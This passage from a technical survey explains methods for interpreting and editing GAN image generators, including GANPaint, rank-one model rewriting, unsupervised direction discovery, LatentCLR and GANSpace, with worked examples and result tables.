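r_edited = (1 − α) ⊙ r + α ⊙ (s p_c).

α is 1 for the class's units in the painted cells and 0 elsewhere, and p_c holds the class's average activations. Setting s to 0 turns the insertion into an ablation. If a class has 20 units and the stroke covers three cells, the edit changes 60 of the 32,768 numbers. A user can also take p_c from another picture to copy the look of its trees or domes, though for domes this changed only the shape, not the colour.

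Bau and colleagues asked 206 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which of two versions of an edited photograph looked more realistic. The main alternative to the adapted generator was to cut the new object out of the generator's picture and blend it into the photograph. Workers preferred the crudest blending method, colour transfer, to the adapted generator in 16.8% of comparisons. They preferred three more advanced blending methods to it in 43.6%, 44.2% and 47.2% of comparisons. The figure was 37.4% for the generator without adaptation and 33.1% for the version with directly fitted weights.

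Adaptation therefore clearly improves on the plain generator. Its lead over the best blending method is small, and a different set of photographs could reverse the order, because the 1,200 comparisons behind each figure covered only 20 edited images.

GANPaint also has the weaknesses of the units it relies on. When a user tried to erase all the chairs from a room, GANPaint left distorted remnants that looked like chair legs. The church generator can't draw cars, so users can't add them to a photograph, although the adaptation preserves cars that are already there.

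Some later work also fits the generator to a single picture. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) describes PTI, which searches for a code and then fine-tunes the generator around it. Other work focuses on faster encoders, such as *MambaStyle* (2025) for StyleGAN. Both approaches have to balance copying the picture faithfully against editing it cleanly.

### Objects that generators leave out

According to MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots*, Bau was helping an artist use GANPaint when he noticed that people kept disappearing from the reconstructed photographs while the rest of the scene remained. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) investigated this by comparing whole collections of pictures and then inverting individual photographs.

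For the first comparison, they ran the segmentation network from dissection on 10,000 training photographs and 10,000 generated pictures, and counted the pixels of each class in each picture. If people cover less area in the generated pictures than in the photographs, the generator draws too few people or draws them too small.

The Fréchet Segmentation Distance combines the pixel counts of named classes into one number. It uses the same formula as FID, but with the means and covariances of these counts instead of Inception features, so a bad score can be traced to particular objects. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an earlier design called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Sampling alone produced a distance of 5.57 between two random sets of real bedrooms.

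The class counts show what each generator lacks:

| Generator | Objects that it draws too little of |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | people, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN, churches | people, cars, fences, palm trees, signboards |
| Progressive GAN, kitchens | chairs, stove exhausts |
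| Progressive GAN, living rooms | coffee tables, ottomans |

The church generator makes up the difference with simpler things, and Bau and colleagues found too much earth, rock and river in its pictures.

People are among the classes that the generator neglects, even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs, so rarity does not fully explain the omissions. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training favours buildings and landscapes because people and cars are harder to draw. This would fit the way a GAN learns, since a church with nobody in front of it still looks real, whereas a badly drawn person makes the picture easy to identify as fake.

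Pixel counts also may not distinguish missing people from malformed ones, because a segmentation network might not recognise a badly drawn person. To find out which was happening, Bau and colleagues inverted photographs in which the objects with low counts were easy to see.

Finding missing objects requires a reliable inversion, because a person missing from the reconstruction may mean either that the generator cannot draw that person or that the search failed. Searching for the latent vector z failed on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, even for pictures the generator had made. Bau and colleagues instead searched for the feature maps r at an intermediate layer. Every generated picture passes through that layer, so the later layers f can produce any picture that the whole generator can. If no r gives the photograph, the generator cannot produce it from any z.

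Their method, layer inversion, has three steps:

1. Train a small network to undo each layer, join these networks into one encoder, and fine-tune it. Applied to a photograph, the encoder gives a first guess z₀.
2. Run the early layers g₁ to gₙ from z₀, adding a correction after each one: r = δₙ + gₙ(⋯ δ₂ + g₂(δ₁ + g₁(z₀))).
3. Adjust the corrections to make f(r) match the photograph, with a penalty of Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² to keep them small.

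On generated pictures, this recovered r and the pixels with over 99% accuracy. Bau and colleagues conclude that when a photograph comes out very different, the generator is the likely cause. This is good evidence but not proof, because every generated test picture had an exact solution, and the penalty keeps the search close to ordinary values of r, so it could miss a better match further away. But we would learn little about what the generator normally generates from an r unlike anything the early layers produce.

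In the reconstructions, people, vehicles and signs were mostly missing entirely rather than blurred or misshapen, so the low pixel counts do reflect missing objects. The generator filled the space with a plausible piece of the scene. Some objects left traces. In the reconstruction of a photograph of newlyweds kissing on church steps, the couple disappeared, but the texture of the wedding dress remained on the door. The bedroom generator, given a dining table with a white tablecloth, produced something like a bed with a white sheet.

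These omissions limit what dissection can find, since a generator that never draws people has no units for drawing them. They are easy to miss because each picture can look convincing by itself. Bau warned MIT News that engineers who train self-driving cars on generated images could fail to notice that their data lacks people and signs.

### A layer as a memory

GANPaint changes the feature maps behind one picture and leaves later pictures unaffected. It also fits its adapted generator to a single photograph. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the generator's weights so that every later picture follows a new rule. In one example, they copied a rider's helmet onto a horse's head and marked a few other horses' heads. The edited generator then drew hats on horses of many sizes and poses, although its training photographs contained no horses with hats.

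The method treats one convolutional layer as a memory. We can picture each grid position sending out a 3 × 3 patch, with the layer adding up the patches where they overlap. This is the same arithmetic as each unit gathering numbers from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

Consider a layer with 512 input channels and 256 output channels. The 512 numbers at one position form the key, k. The patch that the position sends out has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers and is the value, v. The layer's weights form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

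v = Wk.

Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, tend to have similar keys. The value determines what the layer draws there. In this view, W stores associations such as "top of a tower → dome", and rewriting a rule means giving an existing key k\* a new value v\*.

If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the matrix Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ would return the correct value for every key, because kᵢᵀkⱼ = 0 for any two different keys. But with 512 channels, at most 512 keys can be at right angles to each other. A generator uses many more, so its keys overlap, and changing the value for one key affects the values for others.

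The problem is therefore to find a change Δ that gives k\* its new value, (W + Δ)k\* = v\*, and alters the values of the other keys as little as possible. Over a large sample of keys kᵢ, the total disturbance is

Σᵢ ‖Δkᵢ‖² = Tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ.

The matrix C records how strongly the channels are active, separately and together. Minimising the disturbance under the condition on k\* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

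Δ = Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k\* and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (dᵀk\*).

Bau and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently, by assuming that the trained W is already the best fit to all its stored pairs.

The change Δ to W is a rank-one matrix because every row is a multiple of dᵀ. An unrestricted change would have 1,179,648 free numbers, but once d is fixed, Δ has only the 2,304 in Λ. The value of any other key k changes by Λ(dᵀk), so a key at right angles to d keeps its old value.

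C⁻¹ shifts the weight change toward channels that other keys use less. Suppose that a layer has two input channels and one output, and that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so other keys use the first channel more. The key k\* = (1, 1) currently gives an output of 2, and we want 7. Then d = C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), dᵀk\* = 1.25 and Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4, so the weights change by (1, 4). This adds the required 5 and causes a disturbance of 1² × 4 + 4² × 1 = 20. Changing both weights by 2.5 would also add 5, but the disturbance would be 31.25.

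In a real generator, each layer also rescales its numbers and applies a nonlinear function, so the formula for Λ is no longer exact. The program keeps the direction d and finds Λ by gradient descent. An object often covers several grid positions with different keys, so an edit may need several directions, the number of which is called the rank of the edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) later adapted the rank-one update to change individual facts in language models, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

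The memory view assumes that a patch's features produce the same image content whatever surrounds them. To test where this holds, Bau and colleagues rendered patches from their own features alone and compared them with patches cropped from complete images. The match was good enough for editing in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN.

### Replacing domes with spires

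One edit makes a StyleGAN2 church generator draw pointed spires instead of domes. The user copies a spire from one generated picture and pastes it over a dome in another. The features at the dome supply the keys, and the features of the spire supply the new values. The user then marks domes in a few more pictures, and the keys at those places determine the directions in which the weights may change. The program then makes a rank-10 change to the weights of the seventh convolutional layer.

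Bau and colleagues applied the edit to 10,000 pictures and compared it with other ways of learning from the same example. They measured unwanted changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the features of a trained network, where 0 means no difference. They also asked people to compare the realism of each alternative with that of the rewritten generator:

| Method | Dome pixels changed | LPIPS outside domes | Judged more realistic than rewriting |
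|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, rank 10 | 92.0% | 0.02 | – |
| Same layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 38.1% |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 27.1% |
| Copying pixels to matching places | 70.0% | 0.08 | 8.9% |
| No edit | – | – | 63.8% |

The second row is the best test of the theory because it shows an edit to the same layer without the limit on directions. That edit disturbed the rest of the picture about 14 times as much as the limited one. Fine-tuning all the weights did even worse, because the generator had so many free parameters that it could fit the example without learning a general rule.

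The 92% may overstate how many domes became spires. A pixel counted as changed when the segmentation network's label for it went from "dome" to "building", so replacing a dome with a plain wall would also have counted. People also preferred the original pictures in 63.8% of comparisons, so the edit made the pictures somewhat less realistic.

Other edits had weaker effects. Replacing domes with trees changed 48.7% of the dome pixels. An edit meant to make faces smile raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%. Several alternatives made more faces smile, up to 94.8%, but changed the rest of the face more. MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* reports that some of the changes the researchers tried did not work at all, so the published edits overrepresent the successes.

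A rule can also connect objects that are far apart. When the kitchen generator draws a window, it usually adds a bright reflection on the table. Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of kitchen images that differed only in whether they had bright windows, swapped the bright and dim reflections within each pair, and used the result as the target for a rank-one edit. After the edit, adding a window made the reflection dimmer. They show this in example pictures but don't measure how reliably it happens.

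They also compared rewriting with dissection. The church generator sometimes draws text like the watermarks on stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Setting the 30 units that best matched the text to zero removed all the marks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed every watermark with little change to the rest of the images, even though its target was a single picture cleaned by zeroing the 30 units.

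The direction d is a weighted mix of all the layer's input channels, so in this case a combination of channels separated the text from the church better than a selection of whole units did. But the rank-one edit also had an advantage unrelated to its direction, because the program could search for the best new values, while ablation could only set units to zero.

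## Learning directions that a second network can tell apart

Bau and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they edited a generator's weights to remove watermarks. To find controls that nobody has thought of, a program needs another way to choose directions, and picking them at random works poorly because random directions in Z are usually entangled.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, searched for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a second network to compare a picture before and after a shift and identify which direction caused the change. If two directions both alter the shape and thickness of a handwritten digit, the network will often confuse them. Training therefore favours directions with different effects, and the hope is that each one changes a single attribute.

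### How the search works

The generator G stays frozen. Training adjusts a matrix A and a second network R, the reconstructor. A has one row for each number in z and K columns, and each column aₖ is a candidate direction. R is an ordinary image-recognition network that takes in two pictures at once. One round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random latent vector z, a direction number k from 1 to K, and a shift size ε between −6 and 6. Sizes closer to zero than 0.5 become 0.5 or −0.5, because very small shifts hardly change the picture.
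2. Generate the pictures G(z) and G(z + εaₖ).
3. Give both pictures to R, which predicts the direction, k̂, and the signed size, ε̂.
4. Adjust R and A together to reduce the prediction error.

The error, averaged over many rounds, is

L = E[L_cl(k, k̂) + λ|ε − ε̂|], with λ = 0.25.

L_cl is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability R assigns to the correct direction. With 120 directions, L_cl is log 120, or about 4.8, if R assigns them all equal probability, and about 0.1 if R assigns the correct one 90%. If R's estimate of the size is also off by 2, that adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the total loss.

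Step 4 changes A as well as R, so the directions shift towards effects that R can recognise. In a generator of handwritten digits, one column of A at first changed both the digit and the thickness of its strokes. By the end of training, it changed only the thickness.

The reconstructor could also reach a high accuracy with directions that are useless for editing, such as one that turns every picture into the same easily recognised picture. The size term discourages this, since R can't predict the size of a shift from a picture that always looks the same. When Voynov and Babenko set λ to 0, such directions did appear. When they raised it to 2, most of the directions became similar, for example by all zooming in.

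A related problem is that if A can take any values, its columns grow very long during training, because adding a huge fixed vector to z swamps the random part and makes almost all the shifted pictures look alike. Voynov and Babenko prevented this by scaling each column to length one, or by also making the columns perpendicular to one another. For the second option, they used the first K columns of the matrix exponential e^S, where Sᵀ = −S, which are always perpendicular and of length one. The two options found similar sets of directions. *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes a later method that trains curved paths in much the same way.

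### Accuracy and human marks

Voynov and Babenko tested the method on four generators. Two were small Spectral Norm GANs, one trained on MNIST handwritten digits (K = 64) and one on anime faces (K = 128). The others were a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA faces (K = 200) and a BigGAN that generates 128 × 128 pixel images (K = 120).

They compared the learned directions with random ones and with the axes of Z, each of which changes one number of z. For these comparisons they kept A fixed and trained only the reconstructor. They then asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to score every direction. Each assessor looked at how ten random pictures changed along a direction, and gave the direction a 1 if it had a consistent effect and changed a single attribute that was easy to interpret, and a 0 otherwise.

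| Generator | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: axes | Accuracy: learned | Mark: random | Mark: axes | Mark: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Accuracy rose for all four generators, but this mainly shows that the training worked, because the training optimises accuracy. The assessors' marks are better evidence, and they rose clearly for digits and anime faces. For CelebA, the learned directions scored only 0.01 more than random ones, and for BigGAN only 0.03 more than the axes. With eleven assessors, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

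BigGAN's axes may do well because the network feeds different parts of z to different layers, so each number already has a limited role. The search added variety. Of the directions that assessors could interpret, 45% of the learned ones changed geometry, such as position or zoom, compared with 17% of the axes. The interpretable axes mostly changed colour and texture, and most of the interpretable random directions only changed the zoom.

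The number of directions matters a great deal in BigGAN:

| K | Accuracy | Average mark | Interpretable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 23 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 68 |
| 120 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 83 |

With only 15 directions, the reconstructor can tell them apart even if each one changes several attributes, so training doesn't favor simpler ones. Adding directions makes the task harder and the directions easier to interpret, up to a point. The pattern was weaker for MNIST, where the average mark was 0.50 with 16 directions, peaked at 0.58 with 32 and fell to 0.46 with 128. Large sets also often contain duplicates, so the 83 interpretable directions in BigGAN provide fewer than 83 different controls.

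A person still has to look through the results, so Voynov and Babenko used an automatic score to rank the most promising directions first. For each direction, they trained a classifier to separate pictures shifted forwards from pictures shifted backwards, then used it to sort real photographs into the same two groups. They trained a second classifier only on the sorted photographs, and the score is its accuracy on the generated pictures. The score should be high if the direction changes something that also varies between real photographs. One person reviewed 128 ranked directions in about ten minutes.

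### Removing the background

One BigGAN direction, which nobody had set out to find, turned the background white and left the main object almost unchanged. It is useful for identifying the object's pixels, which people otherwise have to mark by hand.

Let h be this direction and c the ImageNet class that BigGAN is drawing. Voynov and Babenko averaged the red, green and blue values of each pixel in the shifted picture, on a scale where 1 is white, and defined

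mask = 1 where G(z + h, c) < 0.95, and 0 elsewhere.

For example, a background pixel that becomes (0.98, 0.97, 0.99) has an average of 0.98 and gets a 0. A brown pixel on a dog averages well below 0.95 and gets a 1. The method then pairs the mask with the original picture, G(z, c), in which the background is still visible. The rule can mislabel white objects as background because their pixels can also pass the threshold.

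They used the masks to train a segmentation network for saliency detection, the task of separating the main object in a photograph from everything else:

1. Run an ImageNet classifier on the training photographs of ECSSD, a saliency benchmark, and keep the 250 classes that appear most often among its top five guesses.
2. Generate pictures of those classes and their masks.
3. Discard any picture whose mask covers less than 5% or more than 50% of the area.
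4. Train the network to predict the mask from the original picture.
5. Test it on real photographs from ECSSD with correct masks.

The network's prediction for each pixel, a number between 0 and 1, differed from the correct value by 0.099 on average (the mean absolute error). That is equivalent to getting about one pixel in ten completely wrong. The result was competitive with other methods that used only image-level labels, and it shows that the direction separates objects from backgrounds accurately enough to train a network that works on real photographs.

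Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020) point out in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models* that the process was not fully unsupervised, because BigGAN had trained on class labels and a person had picked out the direction. They repeated the experiment with BigBiGAN, which trains on ImageNet pictures without labels, and automated the choice of direction. For each of 120 learned directions, the program fits two colour rules to reproduce the shifted picture, using whichever rule works better at each pixel. It drops the 30% of directions whose rules fit worst, then picks the one whose two rules differ most. In BigBiGAN, one rule lightened pixels and the other darkened them, which gives a mask directly.

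On ECSSD, the masks from the earlier method had an IoU of 0.648 with the correct ones. The basic version of the new method scored 0.626, which rose to 0.684 after generating pictures similar to real ImageNet photographs and filtering out bad masks. Three older, hand-designed methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (2021) automates the search for a similar direction in many kinds of GAN.

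The background direction doesn't work on every picture. When Voynov and Babenko applied it to BigGAN's coral reefs, which have no obvious main object, the whole picture went white. People named the direction "background removal" after seeing it work on pictures with a clear foreground.

### Are distinct changes meaningful changes?

The method assumes that changes which are easy to tell apart are also meaningful to people. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applies the method to medical images. It argues that the learned directions are likely to be meaningful and to affect all images equally, because otherwise the reconstructor could not easily distinguish them.

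The reconstructor can tell directions apart even when people don't find them meaningful. On anime faces, it identified 128 random directions with 85% accuracy, when guessing would give less than 1%, but people gave the same kind of directions an average mark of 0.00. A direction can change hair, pose and colour at once and still be easy to recognise if it changes them in a similar way each time.

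High reconstructor accuracy isn't enough to make directions meaningful. In BigGAN, the reconstructor recognised random directions more accurately than the axes (0.76 to 0.66), but people preferred the axes (0.66 to 0.19). On MNIST, removing the size term left the accuracy at 0.88 but lowered the average mark from 0.47 to 0.27. How well the method works also depends on the size term and the number of directions, and someone has to choose both.

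Assessors' marks are subjective, so another way to test the assumption is to use pictures whose underlying factors are known. In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on four collections of such pictures, in which properties like an object's shape, colour and angle vary independently. They found ten directions with each of four methods, including GANSpace, which takes principal components and needs less computation, and SeFa, which computes directions from the generator's weights.

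They scored each set with the mutual information gap, describing every picture by its position along the ten directions. For each factor, the gap is how much more information the best direction carries about it than the second-best does, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reconstructor method had the lowest average score on three of the four collections. On one of those three, it scored 0.073, while the other methods scored between 0.155 and 0.198.

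Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that the limit of ten directions may have hurt the reconstructor method, because unlike the others it has no built-in ranking for choosing the best ten from a larger set. The BigGAN results support this explanation, since small sets of directions were the hardest to interpret there too. Ren, Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the collections in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021), and the reconstructor method didn't come last on any. On faces, where they scored how cleanly each method edited four attributes, it did slightly better than GANSpace and SeFa. The order of the methods therefore seems to depend on the pictures and the set-up.

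### LatentCLR: comparing changes inside the generator

*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) also learns distinguishable directions, but without the reconstructor. It compares the changes that directions cause in feature maps partway through the generator. A direction should cause similar changes in different pictures, and those changes should differ from the ones other directions cause.

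For a batch of N latent vectors and K directions, the method works as follows:

1. Shift each vector zᵢ along each direction k to get zᵢᵏ.
2. Run the generator up to a chosen layer, which gives the features G_f(zᵢᵏ).
3. Subtract the features of the unshifted vector: fᵢᵏ = G_f(zᵢᵏ) − G_f(zᵢ).
4. Adjust the directions to reduce a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity within some pairs and penalises it within others.

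The loss for one shifted vector is

ℓ(zᵢᵏ) = −log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ].

Here sim is the cosine between two changes, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The numerator sums over the same direction applied to other pictures, and the denominator sums over all the other directions. With two pictures, two directions and τ = 1, if changes from the same direction have a similarity of 0.9 across the two pictures and changes from different directions have a similarity of 0.1, the loss is −log(e^0.9 / (2e^0.1)) = −0.11. If every similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

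This loss encourages each direction to have the same effect in every picture, and does so more directly than the reconstructor. But it still doesn't require the effect to be simple, so a direction that consistently changes both pose and hair colour could score well.

A direction in LatentCLR can also depend on the picture. Yüksel and colleagues tried a fixed vector θ, a vector Mz, where M is a learned matrix, and a vector that a small neural network computes from z. They scaled each vector to a set length. The fixed vector was enough for zoom, rotation and background removal. On StyleGAN2 faces, the neural network found three kinds of smile.

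Training took about 20 minutes for 32 directions in BigGAN and 12 minutes for 100 in StyleGAN2, on two graphics processors. Yüksel and colleagues trained the BigGAN directions on a single class, the bulbul (a songbird), and found directions that control zoom, rotation, contrast and the background. Many of these also worked on other classes. One direction made the bird sit on a branch, and when applied to bulldogs it made them sit down or stand up. Training on other classes produced more specific controls, such as lettuce on cheeseburgers and the time of day in images of barns.

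These examples come from looking at selected pictures. To measure the edits, Yüksel and colleagues generated 500 faces for each of three attributes, moved them along the matching direction from each method, and scored the results with trained attribute predictors. Each cell gives the score after moving forwards and then backwards:

| Attribute | Before editing | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
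| Smile | 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.11 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
| Lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.66 / 0.36 |

LatentCLR did about as well as GANSpace on smiles and produced the largest increases in age and lipstick. Differences in step size could explain part of this, because the methods measure edit strength in different units. The scores also don't measure whether the edits changed anything else in the face. Yüksel and colleagues judged by eye that LatentCLR's edits to pictures of huskies were less entangled than GANSpace's. They did not compare LatentCLR with Voynov and Babenko's method.

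They also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about the 32 bulbul directions. When asked whether the change was meaningful, participants answered "yes" for an average of 14.37 directions, "maybe" for 10.03 and "no" for 6.21. The paper reports that participants found 82% of the directions meaningful, but this counts every answer except "no" and seems to be the figure for a different question, about whether the change was obvious. Counting the answers about meaningfulness the same way gives 80.59%, and counting only "yes" gives 45%.

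Ren and colleagues tested the two training goals more directly with a related method called DisCo. It also compares changes, but in the output of an extra network that takes the finished pictures as input. On one dataset with known factors, the contrastive version had a mutual information gap of 0.562, while a version that predicted the direction and size of the shift scored 0.002. This comparison used a single random seed, and DisCo includes two additions that LatentCLR lacks. One pushes each direction to affect only one of the extra network's outputs, and the other treats very similar changes as coming from the same direction. Without these additions, the contrastive version scored 0.134.

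The second addition addresses a problem that both earlier methods share. Ren and colleagues note that many directions in latent space have the same meaning. If two directions make a face smile, a contrastive loss pushes them apart, and a reconstructor loses accuracy whenever it confuses them. Either method may then make one direction change something else as well, so that the two are easier to tell apart.

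Researchers have since used the contrastive loss outside GANs. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta et al., 2025) uses it to find which changes in microscope images of cells affect a classifier's decision. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu et al., 2026) uses it to find directions that change how a robot moves. People don't need to judge what each direction means, because the researchers can measure where it moves the robot's gripper and choose one that leads towards the target. In tests on a real robot arm, this raised the score from 32% to 79%.

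## GANSpace: principal components of the generator's activations

GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, finds directions without any training, unlike Voynov and Babenko's method and LatentCLR. It collects a large sample of a generator's internal codes, finds the directions along which they vary most, and gives the user a slider for each one. The assumption is that if the codes differ mainly along a few directions, those directions probably control the main differences between the pictures.

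### Principal component analysis

GANSpace finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA treats the data as a cloud of points and finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as dimensions.

Take a cloud of four points: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0). The variance along the horizontal axis, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5, and it is also 5 along the vertical axis. The covariance matrix C holds these two variances on its diagonal. Its other entries are both 4, the average product of the two coordinates, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The variance along any direction v of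 length one is

vᵀCv = 5v₁² + 5v₂² + 8v₁v₂ = 5 + 8v₁v₂.

The variance along v is largest when v₁ and v₂ are equal, which gives v = (0.71, 0.71) and a variance of 9. The second component is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1. The first component accounts for 9 / 10 = 90% of the total variance, so describing each point only by its position along that line would lose 10% of the variance. In any number of dimensions, the components are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

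PCA on the latent vectors z would be useless. The entries of z are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance matrix C is the identity and vᵀCv = 1 for every unit vector v. PCA on a sample of z's would still produce components, but their order would depend only on chance. PCA is useful only at a layer where the network has already made the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

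### From components to edits

In StyleGAN, the mapping network M does the stretching. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a million random z's and compute w = M(z) for each.
2. Compute the principal components of the w's and store them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit a picture with w′ = w + Vx, where x holds one slider setting for each component and every setting starts at 0.

This takes about two minutes on a high-end desktop computer. Härkönen and colleagues also tried computing the components of feature maps and transferring them back to W, but the components of w worked better.

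BigGAN has no mapping network, so they took the components of the features y that its first linear layer produces. The user can only change z, so the method then has to find the direction in Z that corresponds to each component:

1. Draw random z's, run them through the first layer, and compute the mean μ and the components v₁, v₂, … of the features.
2. Draw a new set of z's. For each one, zⱼ, compute its position along component k, which is xⱼᵏ = vₖᵀ(yⱼ − μ).
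3. Use linear regression to find the direction uₖ that best predicts the z's from those positions:

uₖ = argmin_u Σⱼ ‖u xⱼᵏ − zⱼ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

uₖ = Σⱼ xⱼᵏ zⱼ / Σⱼ (xⱼᵏ)².

The direction is thus a weighted sum of latent vectors. Vectors whose activations lie far along the component, on either side, get the largest weights in magnitude, and those on the negative side get negative weights. An edit is z′ = z + Ux, where the columns of U are the directions uₖ. The computation takes about an hour and a half for BigGAN.

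In theory, when the first layer is linear, the regression recovers the directions that SeFa, a later method, computes from that layer's weights. In practice, *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) found that GANSpace's BigGAN directions were not at right angles to one another. It took a third of a second to compute perpendicular directions that cause the largest possible change at the layer where z enters. Moving z three units along one of the first 50 of these directions changed the picture by an average LPIPS distance of 0.054, compared with 0.033 for GANSpace, though a larger change is not necessarily a cleaner one.

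### Editing only some layers

The largest components often change several things at once. In a StyleGAN2 face generator, the second component turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN takes a separate copy of w at each of its 18 layers, so GANSpace can add the component to only some of the copies. When Härkönen and colleagues added the second component only at the first three layers, the head still turned, but gender and identity changed much less.

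They found many other controls by choosing a component and a range of layers:

| Component | Layers changed | Main effect on a face |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | all | head rotation and gender |
| 2nd | 1–3 | head rotation |
| 5th | 6–18 | lighting, without the changes in age and hairstyle that the full component causes |
| 11th | 8–9 | hair colour |
| 12th | 1–5 | height of the hair above the forehead |
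| 38th | 1–5 | roundness of the face |

BigGAN feeds z into its later layers as well as its first, and Härkönen and colleagues modified it so that each layer could receive a different z. BigGAN was never trained this way, and they judged its edits more entangled than StyleGAN's. They still found controls for the lushness of foliage, the time of day and the amount of cloud.

The BigGAN components seemed to be the same regardless of ImageNet class. For example, a component computed from husky images changed the zoom in every class tested. Later components could have different meanings in different classes, as when making the image bluer suggested winter in some classes and night in others.

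### What the components control

In all the generators Härkönen and colleagues examined, only the first 20 or so components changed the layout or viewpoint. Later components changed the background, the object's appearance and fine details.

In the face generator, the first 100 of the 512 components hold 85% of the variance, the first 200 hold 92.5% and the first 400 hold 98.5%. If w varied equally in all directions, 100 components would hold only about 20%. To see what the small components contribute, Härkönen and colleagues set all but the first K to their average values:

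w → μ + V_K V_Kᵀ(w − μ),

where μ is the average w and V_K holds the first K components. With K = 100, the faces kept nearly all their overall features, and restoring the other 412 components made only small adjustments to shape and tone.

GANSpace also tests whether positions along different components are independent, since PCA guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. The mutual information between pairs of components was 0 to 0.3 bits, compared with an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits for each position alone. A face's position on one component is therefore almost no help in predicting its position on another. Testing pairs can't rule out dependence among three or more components.

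The distribution of positions along each component also had a single peak and was roughly bell-shaped. Härkönen and colleagues found no separate clusters in W, although they had thought that it might contain some, such as one for faces with glasses and one for faces without. They suggest that a simple random draw for each component could replace the mapping network and would need far fewer parameters.

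To show that the components differ from arbitrary directions, they used a StyleGAN2 cat generator and split the 512 coordinates of w into a set of eight and a set of 504. They then randomised one set while holding the other fixed:

| Coordinates | Fix the eight, randomise the rest | Randomise the eight, fix the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First eight principal components | pose and camera stay the same, appearance changes | pose and camera change, appearance stays the same |
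| Eight random directions | almost everything changes | almost nothing changes |

Part of this contrast follows from how PCA works. Eight random directions hold on average 8 / 512 = 1.6% of the variance, so changing them was bound to have little effect, and changing the first eight components was bound to have more. The separation of pose from appearance is more informative, because high variance alone doesn't explain why the first eight components should control pose and leave appearance unchanged. This separation is less clean for datasets of aligned images, where the first few components often change the subject's identity as well as its pose.

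### Entanglements and missing combinations

Limiting an edit to chosen layers did not separate every attribute. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more of a family car put it in woods or on a city street. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Moving a face towards the male end of the gender edit sometimes added a microphone.

Härkönen and colleagues trace these side effects to the training photographs. Advertisements tend to show sports cars on open roads, and dogs in portraits may open their mouths more often in some poses than in others. The alignment of the photographs also matters. The faces were all in the same position in the training photographs, and no component of the face generator moved the face sideways or up and down.

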